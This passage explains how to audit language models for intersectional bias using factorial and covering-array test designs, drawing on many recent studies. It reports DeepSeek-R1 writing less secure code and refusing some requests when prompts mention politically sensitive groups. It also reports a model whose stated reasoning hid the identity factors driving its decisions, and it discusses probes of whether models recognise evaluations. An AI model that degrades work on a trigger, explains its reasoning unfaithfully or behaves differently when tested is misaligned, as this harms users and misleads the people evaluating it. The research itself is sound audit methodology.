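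Zhang and colleagues conclude that model rankings often become unstable when they add attributes, but the scores they report for combinations of race and gender suggest only modest changes. Across the four tasks, 16 comparisons add "White" or "Black" to items on gender, or "male" or "female" to items on race. The rank correlations between the original and new scores range from 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 means the same order. The lowest correlation comes from the selection task, where most models scored above 0.93, so tiny changes could reorder them. Rankings may be less stable for other attributes or when several are added at once.

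### A changed answer is not yet an interaction

Comparing "the female employee" with "the older female employee" measures the effect of age among women. To find an interaction, a tester also needs the effect of age among men or among employees of unstated gender. In the earlier CV scores, switching a woman from group A to group B under the neutral wording lowers her score from 62 to 44. The same switch lowers men's scores by 6 points, so only 12 points of the women's 18-point drop are an interaction. ComFair's paired design compares the women's two scores but doesn't include the men's.

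Some changes may have nothing to do with identity. Zhang and colleagues ran each item once, so random variation contributes to both rates. To check whether any extra word would have the same effect, they tested five models on items from the selection task with "standing" added. On average, "Black" raised F1 by 0.102 and "White" raised it by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008.

This suggests that the identity words matter, but the check is hard to reconcile with the main results for the same task, where "Black" changed these five models' scores by at most 0.017. The check may have used a different set of items, in which case it is weak evidence about the main results.

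### Measuring confidence

A model's confidence in an answer can also fall without the answer changing. WinoIdentity, a benchmark by Khan and colleagues (2025), tests for this with sentences in which the model must identify whom a pronoun refers to. Zhang and colleagues say it has 245,700 items with one or two identity attributes and compares the model's confidence across identities. They cite it as evidence that testing combined identities can lead to different conclusions from testing single attributes.

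Measuring a model's confidence can reveal an interaction that counting errors would miss. In an invented example, a model gives the correct reading a probability of 90% when a sentence mentions neither of two attributes, 80% when it mentions only the first, 85% when it mentions only the second and 60% when it mentions both. If the two effects simply added, the probability for both would be 75%, so the interaction is −15 points. The model would still choose the correct reading every time, because its probability stays above 50%.

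A model should be less confident where it makes more mistakes, so a gap in confidence is not always a fault. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) therefore compares confidence with accuracy, though only for gender. In most of its models, confidence matched accuracy less closely for female pronouns than for male ones. Gemma-2-9B had the closest match of any model for male pronouns and the worst for female ones. A test of combined identities could make the same comparison for each combination.

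### More than two attributes

None of these résumé audits crosses more than two identity attributes. The imaginary hiring assistant example has five, which form ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four and one set of five. An audit of ethnicity and gender tests one of these 26 sets. If none of its résumés disclose a disability, it can't detect a bias that appears only when one is disclosed. It also can't show whether an interaction it finds would be the same for older applicants or for parents.

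Interactions among more attributes would also be hard to measure, because each added attribute doubles the standard error. With An and colleagues' 361,000 résumés, the standard error would rise from about 0.08 points for the interaction of race and gender to about 0.32 for a four-way interaction. An interaction of 0.459 points, which was easy to detect with two attributes, would then be less than 1.5 standard errors from zero.

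ComFair includes items with several added attributes, but a higher error rate on those items does not show a higher-order interaction, because it could come from the effects of individual words or from interactions between pairs of words. Isolating a three-way interaction requires testing all eight combinations of the three attributes being present or absent, with the rest of the item unchanged. Even the IndiPersona audit, which gave each persona six attributes, compared only pairs of attributes with an additive prediction.

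## Audits that combine identity or topic with context and wording

An audit that uses one fixed prompt measures a model's bias only under that prompt. Even a precise result can mislead, because the effect of a name or group label may depend on the rest of the text.

### Company details in hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview candidates whose names signalled their race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With simple prompts, the race gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less in all four open models. They then added the name, location and workplace culture of a real company, Meta. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. The gaps in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini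 2.5 Flash rose from almost zero to between 6 and 9 points.

A tester who used only the simple prompt would have passed all of these models. For Mistral, the interaction between race and context is 9 points, much larger than the race gap with the simple prompt.

The commercial models' bias stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks removed a suspected cause, the phrases about diversity in Meta's description of its culture. It is still unclear which detail matters, because they added the company's name, location and culture at the same time.

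The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason before answering, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, which leaves little room for a gap, so Karvonen and Marks replaced it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This means the model and the instruction changed together for Claude. Karvonen and Marks added company details, reasoning and the top-10% rule selectively. Testing all eight combinations, one prompt each, would show which of them interact.

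Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, its reasoning never mentioned either.

Some biases carry over to very different contexts. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women when the prompts, company and résumés were all Japanese, the same bias that earlier studies had found in Western settings.

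### Emergency calls with no obvious answer

Bias has less influence on a model's answer when the facts make the right answer clear. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to give invented emergency calls a priority from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). The two calls in each of 15 pairs differed in one cue, such as whether a man who left a bag in the subway wore Islamic dress. Repeated tests in English and Mandarin produced 19,800 answers.

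The cue changed the priority by an average of 0.015 levels in six calls about violence in progress and 0.207 levels in the nine more ambiguous calls. Guey and colleagues seem to have grouped the calls after seeing the results, which weakens their significance test. The averages also leave out direction, so random variation alone makes them larger where a model's answers are less stable.

The direction of the effect also depended on the call. In English, signs that a person was Muslim raised the priority of the call about an abandoned bag by 0.385 levels but lowered the priority of the call about a man loitering near a monument by 0.233. An audit that averaged the two would find only a small effect.

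Language changed the size of each bias, but the changes nearly cancelled out overall:

| Cue | Average change, English | Average change, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.133 | 0.128 |

An English-only audit would have found about half as much gender bias as one in Mandarin. The Mandarin calls also had Chinese street names and institutions, so language may not be the only reason for the difference.

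### The wording of a job advert

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the job advert instead of the instructions. They asked six small open models to act as recruiters and rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited candidates with identical qualifications. The adverts used either inclusive language, such as "equal employment opportunity", or language that can signal exclusion, such as "seamless cultural fit".

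| Candidate | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |

The largest combined effect is for Black candidates, whose scores fell by 1.20 points more than those of white candidates when the adverts used "cultural fit" wording instead of inclusive wording. Black candidates scored 1.29 points above white candidates with the inclusive adverts and 0.09 above them with the "cultural fit" adverts. On average, the "cultural fit" adverts mostly removed an advantage, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the effect as a penalty on non-white candidates. Mistral was an exception, scoring non-white candidates 1.27 points lower than white ones with the "cultural fit" adverts. The experiment had no neutral advert, so it can't show how much of the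 difference comes from each kind of wording.

In a second task, the models played job seekers and rated their interest in the adverts. The gap did reverse in this task, with Black personas 0.37 points more interested than white ones in the inclusive adverts and 0.54 points less interested in the others.

For gender, the adverts used either competitive words such as "decisive" or cooperative ones such as "supportive". As recruiters, the models scored women 0.82 points lower and men 0.26 points lower with competitive adverts than with cooperative ones. Only the drop for women was statistically significant, but Kitahara and Yamaguchi did not test whether the two drops differed. The jobs also differed, with titles such as "Senior Sales Strategist" in competitive adverts and "Patient Care Coordinator" in cooperative ones. When the titles were hidden, the drops were 0.69 points for women and 0.28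 for men, though the descriptions may still have revealed the type of job.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi also crossed race with gender in the job-seeker task and found no evidence of an interaction, whereas An and colleagues did find evidence of one in their résumé audit. Kitahara and Yamaguchi suggest that gender may have little effect when adverts have strong racial connotations. If so, whether two identities interact also depends on the wording, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only one possible explanation for the different results.

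### Audits where wording made little difference

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) ran a larger audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, and found almost no effect of format or wording. They tested a claim from *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests for financial aid, that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, follow-up tests also ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the one *FairFund-Bench* reported.

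When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, two rewordings of the instructions barely changed the race gap. The interactions between race and wording were −0.01 and −0.02, with margins of error of less than 0.1. The rewordings had at first seemed to reverse the gap, shifting it by 0.32 points, but the Black names in that part of the experiment happened to be on weaker applications. A tester who varies the wording therefore has to use the same applications for every group and every wording.

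These results are compatible with those of Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran rephrased short instructions, while Karvonen and Marks gave models new information about the employer. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) also found that rephrasing mattered little. It rewrote a test of geographic bias in four ways, and neither of the two commercial models looked less biased under the original wording than under the rewrites.

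Some of the changes in a model's answers after rewording are just noise. *BiAxisBias* gave models five equivalent versions of a question, and 17.1% of their answers changed at least once. When each question was asked three times, 10.5% of answers changed if the wording varied and 6.3% changed if it stayed the same. Each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points between wordings, but the ranking of models stayed much the same.

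Rewording is also a useful control for identity swaps. *Compared to What?* (2026) repeated an audit of how models treat patients in pain. For nearly every significant difference between demographic groups, paraphrasing the case or adding an unrelated sentence also had a significant effect.

### Politically sensitive topics and insecure code

Mentioning a topic in a prompt can affect how a model performs an unrelated task. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company. The US security firm gave the model 50 coding tasks and, in some tests, used its instructions to describe who the code was for. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without such a description and in 27.2% when told the code was "for an industrial control system based in Tibet".

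CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of phrases on all 50 tasks, five times each, or 30,250 prompts in total. Each combination therefore got only 250 answers. If the answers were independent, the increase of 8.2 points would have a standard error of about 3.8 points, and chance alone would produce one or two increases that large among 120 comparisons with the baseline. The comparison may be more precise than this because every combination used the same tasks. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, significantly increased vulnerabilities, but does not give the rates.

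The two published rates can't show an interaction either, because that would require the rates for an industrial control system with no location and for Tibet with no industrial control system. CrowdStrike probably has this data. Its list has 25 contexts and nine geopolitical phrases, counting "none" in each, and 13 of the contexts are specific organisations. Crossing the other 12 contexts with all nine phrases and testing the 13 organisations on their own would give exactly 121 combinations.

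Two other features of the test could have affected the rates. Another language model judged the code, and it was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had checked. Its mistakes would skew the comparison if they were more common in code written for particular groups. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, so the code it did write for them may have covered a different mix of tasks than its code for other groups.

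On LessWrong, gersonkroiz describes several failed attempts to reproduce the result, but notes that CrowdStrike had left out many details and that the replication team lacked a security background. One test used 282 samples from a different set of coding tasks and a conventional code analyser instead of a language model. gersonkroiz saw no noticeable difference between two of the sensitive phrases and a control. Even with 282 answers for each phrase, such a test would miss an 8-point increase about a third of the time.

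CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but suggests that training DeepSeek-R1 to comply with Chinese rules may have taught it negative associations with certain groups and worsened its code as a side effect. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports earlier CrowdStrike results that complicate this explanation, because code for the Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as usual and hostility to that group is not specific to China.

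Part of the effect could also be ordinary sensitivity to wording. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that removing a single phrase from a coding prompt can change how often models write insecure code. The USA is the only location on CrowdStrike's list that is not politically sensitive in China. Adding 20 more such locations, such as Peru or Norway, would show how much the rate of insecure code varies between places for reasons unrelated to politics.

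### Three instructions in one prompt

Real prompts often combine several instructions. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested all 27 combinations of three output formats (free text, JSON or XML), three personas (none, a developer or a senior expert) and three levels of urgency. Five OpenAI models each attempted 164 Python problems with every combination.

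For the eight combinations that included a format, a persona and urgency, Jadhav and colleagues added the three separate effects to the baseline and called the departure from this prediction a three-way interaction. For GPT-4o-mini it averaged −7.6 percentage points. But this subtracts too little. Three instructions form three pairs, and any interaction within a pair remains in the result:

reported term = format × persona + format × urgency + persona × urgency + true three-way term

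The paper's published averages are enough to separate these terms for GPT-4o-mini:

| Term | Average size, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Format × persona | about +1 |
| Format × urgency | about −10 |
| Persona × urgency | about +1 |
| True three-way term | about 0 |

Nearly all of the reported effect therefore comes from one pair. For GPT-4o, the same calculation changes the three-way term from −4.2 to about +1. Individual combinations could still have three-way effects that cancel out in these averages.

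The interaction between format and urgency is mostly that their separate gains don't add together. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with the plain prompt, about 80% with only a format added, and about 83% with only urgency added. If the gains had added together, it would have solved 89% with both, but it solved 79%.

Jadhav and colleagues found a negative term in all eight combinations for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all eight calculations use the same baseline score and count it twice. If that score were 2 points too low by chance, every term would be 4 points too low.

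The mistake matters when choosing tests because finding a true three-way interaction would require tests that cover triples of instructions, while this interaction appears in tests that cover pairs.

### A trend that changes direction with the prompt

Changing the prompt can even reverse a comparison between models. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies a common way to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers record the model's internal activity on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that resemble ordinary use, then score how well the average difference between the two separates new examples.

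Two published studies disagree about whether this score rises or falls with model size. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six ordinary-use framings, and applied all 36 pairs to the same task text. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. For one evaluation framing, changing only the ordinary-use framing moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Both published results fall inside this range, so the choice of framing alone could explain the disagreement.

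A correlation across four models is a weak statistic, but the choice of test examples does not explain the reversals. When Noël split the examples in half, each pair of framings produced similar trends in both halves. Two other model families also showed trends in both directions, though 83% of the pairs in one family agreed on the direction.

Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. The interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and test example, so adding examples would barely improve the comparison between models. Noël measures reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the differences between models are perfectly reproducible. With one framing, reliability was 0.018. An unlimited number of examples would raise it to 0.021, and an unlimited number of framings would raise it to 0.541. These estimates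 are imprecise because they come from only four models, but reliability with one framing was also low in the other two families.

### Wording as a sampled factor

A test can include every level of some factors, such as the three languages a company uses, but its wordings are usually a small sample of those that people could write. Noël's analysis uses *generalizability theory*, which estimates how much a score would change under other, equally acceptable conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, also notes that prompts can be treated as a random factor, meaning a sample from a larger set.

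The same idea applies to a bias audit. Suppose a tester measures a gender gap by giving *n* CVs to a model under each of *k* wordings. The variance of the average gap is then

τ_w²/*k* + τ_c²/*n* + σ²/(*kn*),

where τ_w is how much the true gap varies between wordings (as a standard deviation), τ_c is how much it varies between CVs, and σ covers everything else. More CVs reduce the last two terms but not the first. If the gap varies between wordings by 4 points, an audit with one wording has a standard error of at least 4 points, however many CVs it uses. Four wordings reduce that minimum to 2 points, and 16 reduce it to 1.

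A search for failures has a similar limit. If one wording in ten triggers a bias, four randomly chosen wordings have a 34% chance of including at least one that does, and the tester needs 29 wordings to raise that chance to 95%. If a model passes under all four, the tester still can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that it would fail under half of all wordings. A covering array doesn't remove this limit, because it is guaranteed to cover only the wordings on the tester's list.

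How much this matters depends on what the audit is for. A company that sends every applicant through the same prompt can test that exact prompt, including its company details, and repeat the test whenever the prompt changes. An audit of a model for general use needs a varied sample of prompts, ideally ones written by real users. Paraphrases by one author may be too similar, and Noël acknowledges that even 36 carefully designed pairs are not a random sample of what researchers write.

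Instructions that change the task should be separate factors, each tested with several phrasings. If the hiring assistant's gender gap shrinks when the prompt includes "rank strictly on merit", the tester can't tell whether the model responded to the idea of merit or to that particular sentence. Testing two or three other phrasings of that instruction would help distinguish these explanations.

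## Choosing tests under a fixed budget

A tester with a fixed budget can try many combinations once or fewer combinations several times. The better choice depends on what each test costs and how much the model's answers vary. For the hiring assistant, the budget could be 240 tests that people write and grade by hand, or 8,640 automatic queries, enough to run every combination once.

### 240 tests written by hand

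Random tests are most likely to miss combinations of ethnicity, job type and prompt wording, the three factors with the most levels. Each test contains one of their 80 combinations, so the probability that 240 random tests all miss a given one is (79/80)^240, or about 5%. On average, the tests miss about four of these 80 combinations, and 12.5 of the 1,850 triples overall. More than 80% of the missed triples combine an ethnic group with a job or a wording, and these are the most important triples to test in an audit of bias in context.

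A covering array of strength three covers every triple, and one fits within the budget. A set of 200 random tests misses 24.8 triples on average, so at least one such set misses 24 or fewer. Adding one test for each missed triple produces a complete array with at most 224 tests.

Combinatorial designs usually have a modest advantage over random testing. *Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing* reports that combinatorial and random testing normally differ by only 10% to 30% in hitting failure-causing combinations of as many features as the array's strength. *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing* (Arcuri and Briand, 2012) shows that the difference shrinks as the number of features grows, and that random tests have some chance of catching failures caused by any number of interacting features. For example, 240 random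 tests have a 63% chance of including a given combination of ethnicity, job, wording and language, while a strength-three array is not guaranteed to include it. But when some combinations are impossible, random testing can do arbitrarily worse than a designed suite.

If the budget is too small for a complete array, a tester can compare candidate suites by the share of combinations they cover. Qin and colleagues examined 295,624 suites for eight open-source projects and found that this share predicts how well a suite detects faults.

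Designing tests also takes time. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) calculate how long systematic tests can take before random ones become more efficient. They assume an ideal systematic method that never tests the same kind of behaviour twice. To show that a program works for a share *x* of its inputs, each systematic test can take at most 1/(e*x*(1 − *x*)) times as long as a random one, where e is about 2.718. For 90% of inputs the limit is 4.1 times, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. With only eight factors, generating an array takes little time compared with writing the tests, so random testing saves no meaningful time here.

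### 8,640 automatic queries

With the larger budget, the tester can run the full factorial once. Each full combination gets only one answer, but smaller combinations get many. If a failure occurs with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *r* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*.

The table applies this to a failure that occurs 5% of the time:

| Levels in the combination | Fewest answers it gets | Chance of seeing the failure |
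|---|---|---|
| 2 | 432 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 108 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 36 | 84% |
| 5 | 12 | 46% |
| 8 | 1 | 5% |

The tester could instead run the 25-test pairwise array 345 times, which takes almost the same number of queries (8,625). But repeating the same 25 tests would leave at least 55 of the 80 combinations of ethnicity, job and wording untried.

The repeated array is also worse for estimating averages, because repeating tests does not reduce the variation between settings. Suppose a pair of levels appears in only one of the 25 tests, its true average score varies between settings with a standard deviation of 4 points, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 20. After 345 repeats, the standard error of the pair's estimated average is still about 4.1 points. The full factorial includes every setting, so the standard error for a pair with 432 answers is 20/√432, or less than 1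 point.

### Repeats or new combinations

Similar reasoning applies to a search for failures. Suppose 2% of combinations contain a bias that appears in 30% of answers. A tester who runs 240 different combinations once each will find an average of 240 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 1.44 biased combinations. Running 48 combinations five times each raises the chance of catching each biased one to 83%, but lowers the average number found to 0.80. The first run of a combination always adds more to the expected number found than a repeat does, so if every query costs the same, the tester should keep trying new combinations until none are left.

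The answer changes if new tests are expensive. Suppose writing and checking a test costs as much as 20 queries, so that running it *r* times costs 20 + *r*. The number of biased combinations found per unit of cost is then proportional to

[1 − 0.7^*r*] / (20 + *r*),

which is highest at seven runs. For the same money, this finds 2.4 times as many biased combinations as running each test once. If the model always gives the same answer to the same test, repeats add nothing.

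Covering arrays are the better choice when each distinct test is expensive to write or grade and the model's answers are stable. When answers are cheap and noisy, spreading them over a full factorial, a balanced fraction or a random sample works better.

A single failure is also weak evidence of bias if the model sometimes fails by chance. If unaffected combinations fail 5% of the time, 240 tests will produce about 12 false alarms alongside the one or two real failures. Running each of the 13 or so failed tests another 20 times helps tell them apart, and takes about 260 queries. The biased combinations should fail about six of those 20 times, compared with about once for the others.

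### When there is no warning

The hardest bias to find appears only in a single full combination, while every test that contains just part of that combination looks normal. Each passing test then rules out only the combination it tried. If the bias is equally likely to be in any of *n* combinations, it is equally likely to turn up on any test from the first to the *n*th, so finding it takes (*n* + 1)/2 tests on average. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) states that no search method can do better. For the hiring assistant, the average is about 4,320 tests.

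Noise greatly increases the number of queries needed. If the biased combination fails only 30% of the time, the tester's best strategy is to go through all 8,640 combinations repeatedly. On average, 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, complete passes miss the bias, and the next pass finds it about halfway through, for a total of about 24,500 queries.

Biases that depend on fewer factors are easier to find because they affect more tests. If the model mistreats one ethnic group for one job under one wording, 108 of the 8,640 full combinations fail. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) gives the average number of tries needed to find a failure when *m* of *n* points fail and the failures could be anywhere as (*n* + 1)/(*m* + 1), which is about 79 here. But these failures all share the same three levels, so a tester who knows which three factors matter can try their 80 combinations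 one at a time until one fails, which takes 40.5 tests on average, about half as many.

Sometimes a tester can get a warning by asking the model for a score instead of a decision. In the earlier example of a model that rejected only applicants with both of two attributes, decisions about applicants with one attribute showed no sign of the problem, but from their scores the tester would have known to try both attributes together.

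### Screen, test, then confirm

When parts of a harmful combination do show a signal, testing in stages can save a lot of effort. A tester with 8,640 queries might divide them equally:

1. Screen all the factors with 2,880 different combinations and look for pairs that depart from their additive predictions.
2. Test the three most suspicious factors in full. If these are ethnicity, job and wording, each of their 80 combinations gets 36 answers, with the other factors varied at random.
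3. Choose one comparison, such as whether the gap between two ethnic groups differs between two jobs under one wording, and collect 720 new answers for each of its four cells.

The final stage should use new CVs, because the screen selects results that look large partly by chance. In the IndiPersona audit, only about half of the flagged cells were significant again with new personas.

Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. In the final stage, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the tester has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.2 points. Running the full factorial once would give a standard error of 1.9 points for a difference between two gaps involving ethnicity and job. After correcting for a search over 292 comparisons, the tester would need a true difference of about 9 points to have the same chance of detecting it.

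The screen is the weak point because its smallest cells get only 144 answers each. With that many answers, a real difference of 4.2 points is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so a tester who kept only results above 2 standard errors would drop it about three times in four. A lower cutoff would keep more real interactions but pass more false ones to the second stage. Screening only for main effects would need fewer answers, but it would miss interactions that cancel out in the averages.

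Experiments on image and text classifiers suggest that results for small combinations often predict those for larger ones. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) measured models' accuracy when several changes, such as blur and brightness, affect an input together. Three changes with six strengths each, counting "none", make 216 tests. Their tool runs the 91 tests with at most two changes, then trains a random forest, a standard prediction method, on the results to estimate the other 125.

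The estimates for groups of tests were off by less than 7% in aggregate, and the tool needed 60% to 80% fewer model runs. With the same number of tests, training on the smallest combinations first gave better predictions than training on a random sample. But the tool predicts a model's accuracy over many inputs, and a rare failure barely changes that average. Also, more blur usually means more errors, but ethnic groups and jobs can't be ordered this way.

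Bayesian methods can help a tester choose follow-up tests. *MaLT* (Ji, Mak and colleagues, 2024) starts with a covering array and then estimates the probability that each combination caused the failures. The tester first assigns every level a probability of causing failures, and a combination's prior probability is the product of its levels' probabilities. That probability drops to zero if the combination appears in a passing test and stays at the prior if the combination is untested.

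In the four-test example, only the test of a woman over 55 applying for a job outside the warehouse failed, leaving three suspect pairs. Suppose the tester gives "woman" and "over 55" a prior of 0.1 each and "non-warehouse job" 0.01. The prior for "woman, over 55" is then 0.01, ten times that of either other pair. After the failure, the probability that this pair is the cause rises to about 83%, compared with 8% for each of the others, so a sensible next test would be a woman over 55 applying for a warehouse job.

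Ji and colleagues propose choosing the tests that most reduce the expected loss from a wrong diagnosis, treating a missed cause as worse than a falsely identified one. They were still developing this step when they published. The method also assumes a single passed test rules out a combination as a cause, which is unsafe for language models because their answers vary. Because the prior multiplies the probabilities of single levels, it assigns low probability to combinations whose levels each seem harmless.

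### Searching for groups nobody listed

An auditor who already has records of real decisions must instead find which groups a model treats worst. The hiring assistant's five identity factors define 863 groups, from those defined by one factor, such as "women", to those defined by all five. A computer can check all 863, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of factors.

Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness to a group by multiplying the group's share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. If a model accepts 50% of all applicants but only 20% of a group that makes up 10% of applicants, the unfairness to that group is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

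The paper proves that finding unfair groups is essentially the same problem as predicting the model's decisions from people's protected attributes. In this example, guessing that the model rejects everyone in the group and accepts everyone else is right 56% of the time, compared with 50% without knowing the group. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance points to a group the model treats differently.

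This connection shows why the search is hard. Learning theorists have shown that finding a rule that is even slightly predictive can be intractable, even when the rule only combines yes/no attributes. Under standard assumptions, for some populations, no algorithm can reliably find the unfair groups in polynomial time. But ordinary prediction methods such as logistic regression often work in practice. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to search real data with 18 protected attributes.

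According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up showed that several standard methods for making models fairer often equalised results for single attributes but left substantial fairness violations for combined groups.

An auditor can also search with a scan statistic, which scores each group by how far its results depart from what was expected and reports the highest score. Kearns and colleagues criticise one such search, by Zhang and Neill in 2016, because considering all possible subgroups creates a severe multiple-testing problem and risks overfitting. If any set of people can count as a group, any imperfect model is unfair to the "group" it got wrong. An auditor can limit false alarms by using simulated data without bias to set the score threshold, as ADDIS does.

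These searches can also miss the worst group. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver that can prove it has found the worst group in a dataset. The solver represents the inclusion of each attribute as a yes/no choice and discards whole families of groups once it can show that none is worse than the worst found so far. In one US census dataset with 12 protected attributes, this meant finding the worst of 56 million possible groups.

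Němeček and colleagues compared their solver with GerryFair, Kearns and colleagues' tool, on five census datasets. Both searched for groups defined by weighted sums of attributes, a broader class than simple combinations. The solver consistently found groups with notably more unfairness, although it ran out of time before proving that they were the worst. An auditor using GerryFair might therefore judge a model fair when the solver could show that it is not.

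Even a provably worst group is only the worst in that sample, so an auditor should check it on new data.

### How much evidence small groups need

In real data, the number of people per group falls quickly as groups become more specific. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes a European audit with three binary attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, which combine into 2,592 groups. A dataset of 100,000 people would have an average of 39 people per group.

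If a model's accuracy in a group of *n* people is *m*, the standard error of that figure is √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*). With 39 people and 80% accuracy, it is 6.4 percentage points, so a 90% confidence interval runs from about 69.5% to 90.5%. Many groups would be smaller than average and have wider intervals.

Researchers disagree about whether this uncertainty justifies a weaker fairness standard. Because Kearns and colleagues multiply each gap by the group's share of the population, small groups can have much larger gaps before the model fails. With a limit of 0.01, the rule permits these gaps:

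| Share of population | Largest permitted gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points |
| 20% | 5 points |
| 5% | 20 points |
| 2% | 50 points |
| 1% or less | any gap |

Kearns and colleagues consider an allowance of this kind necessary, since nobody can reliably estimate a gap for a tiny group. Himmelreich and colleagues reply that this lowers the standard for the people it should protect. A group may also be small only in the data, because data often underrepresent disadvantaged people.

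The rule also discourages developers from collecting more data. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for one group. If that group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007 and the model passes. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.14 and the model fails, even if its accuracy has not changed.

Himmelreich and colleagues instead set the same minimum accuracy for every group and treat uncertainty separately. An "optimist" calls the model fair unless the data show that some group falls below the minimum, while a "pessimist" calls it unfair until the data show that every group is above it. If the minimum is 70%, the group of 39 people passes the optimist's test but narrowly fails the pessimist's.

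The optimist's test can reward a developer for not checking a group, because a model is hard to fail when there is very little data on that group. The pessimist's test removes that incentive but can require a very large sample. If a model is 75% accurate in every group, showing that each one exceeds 70% takes about 200 people per group, or more than half a million across 2,592 groups. These figures don't include a correction for the number of groups.

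An auditor can hold every group to the same standard and report each as passing, failing or unresolved. Uncertainty about a small group is a good reason to withhold a verdict, but not to permit a larger gap. Testers who use invented applicants can also reduce the uncertainty by creating as many members of a rare group as they need. In the hiring assistant example, applicants have 180 full combinations of identity attributes, so 8,640 queries give 48 answers for each combination. An acceptance rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the tester could halve it with another 144 queries for each unresolved group.
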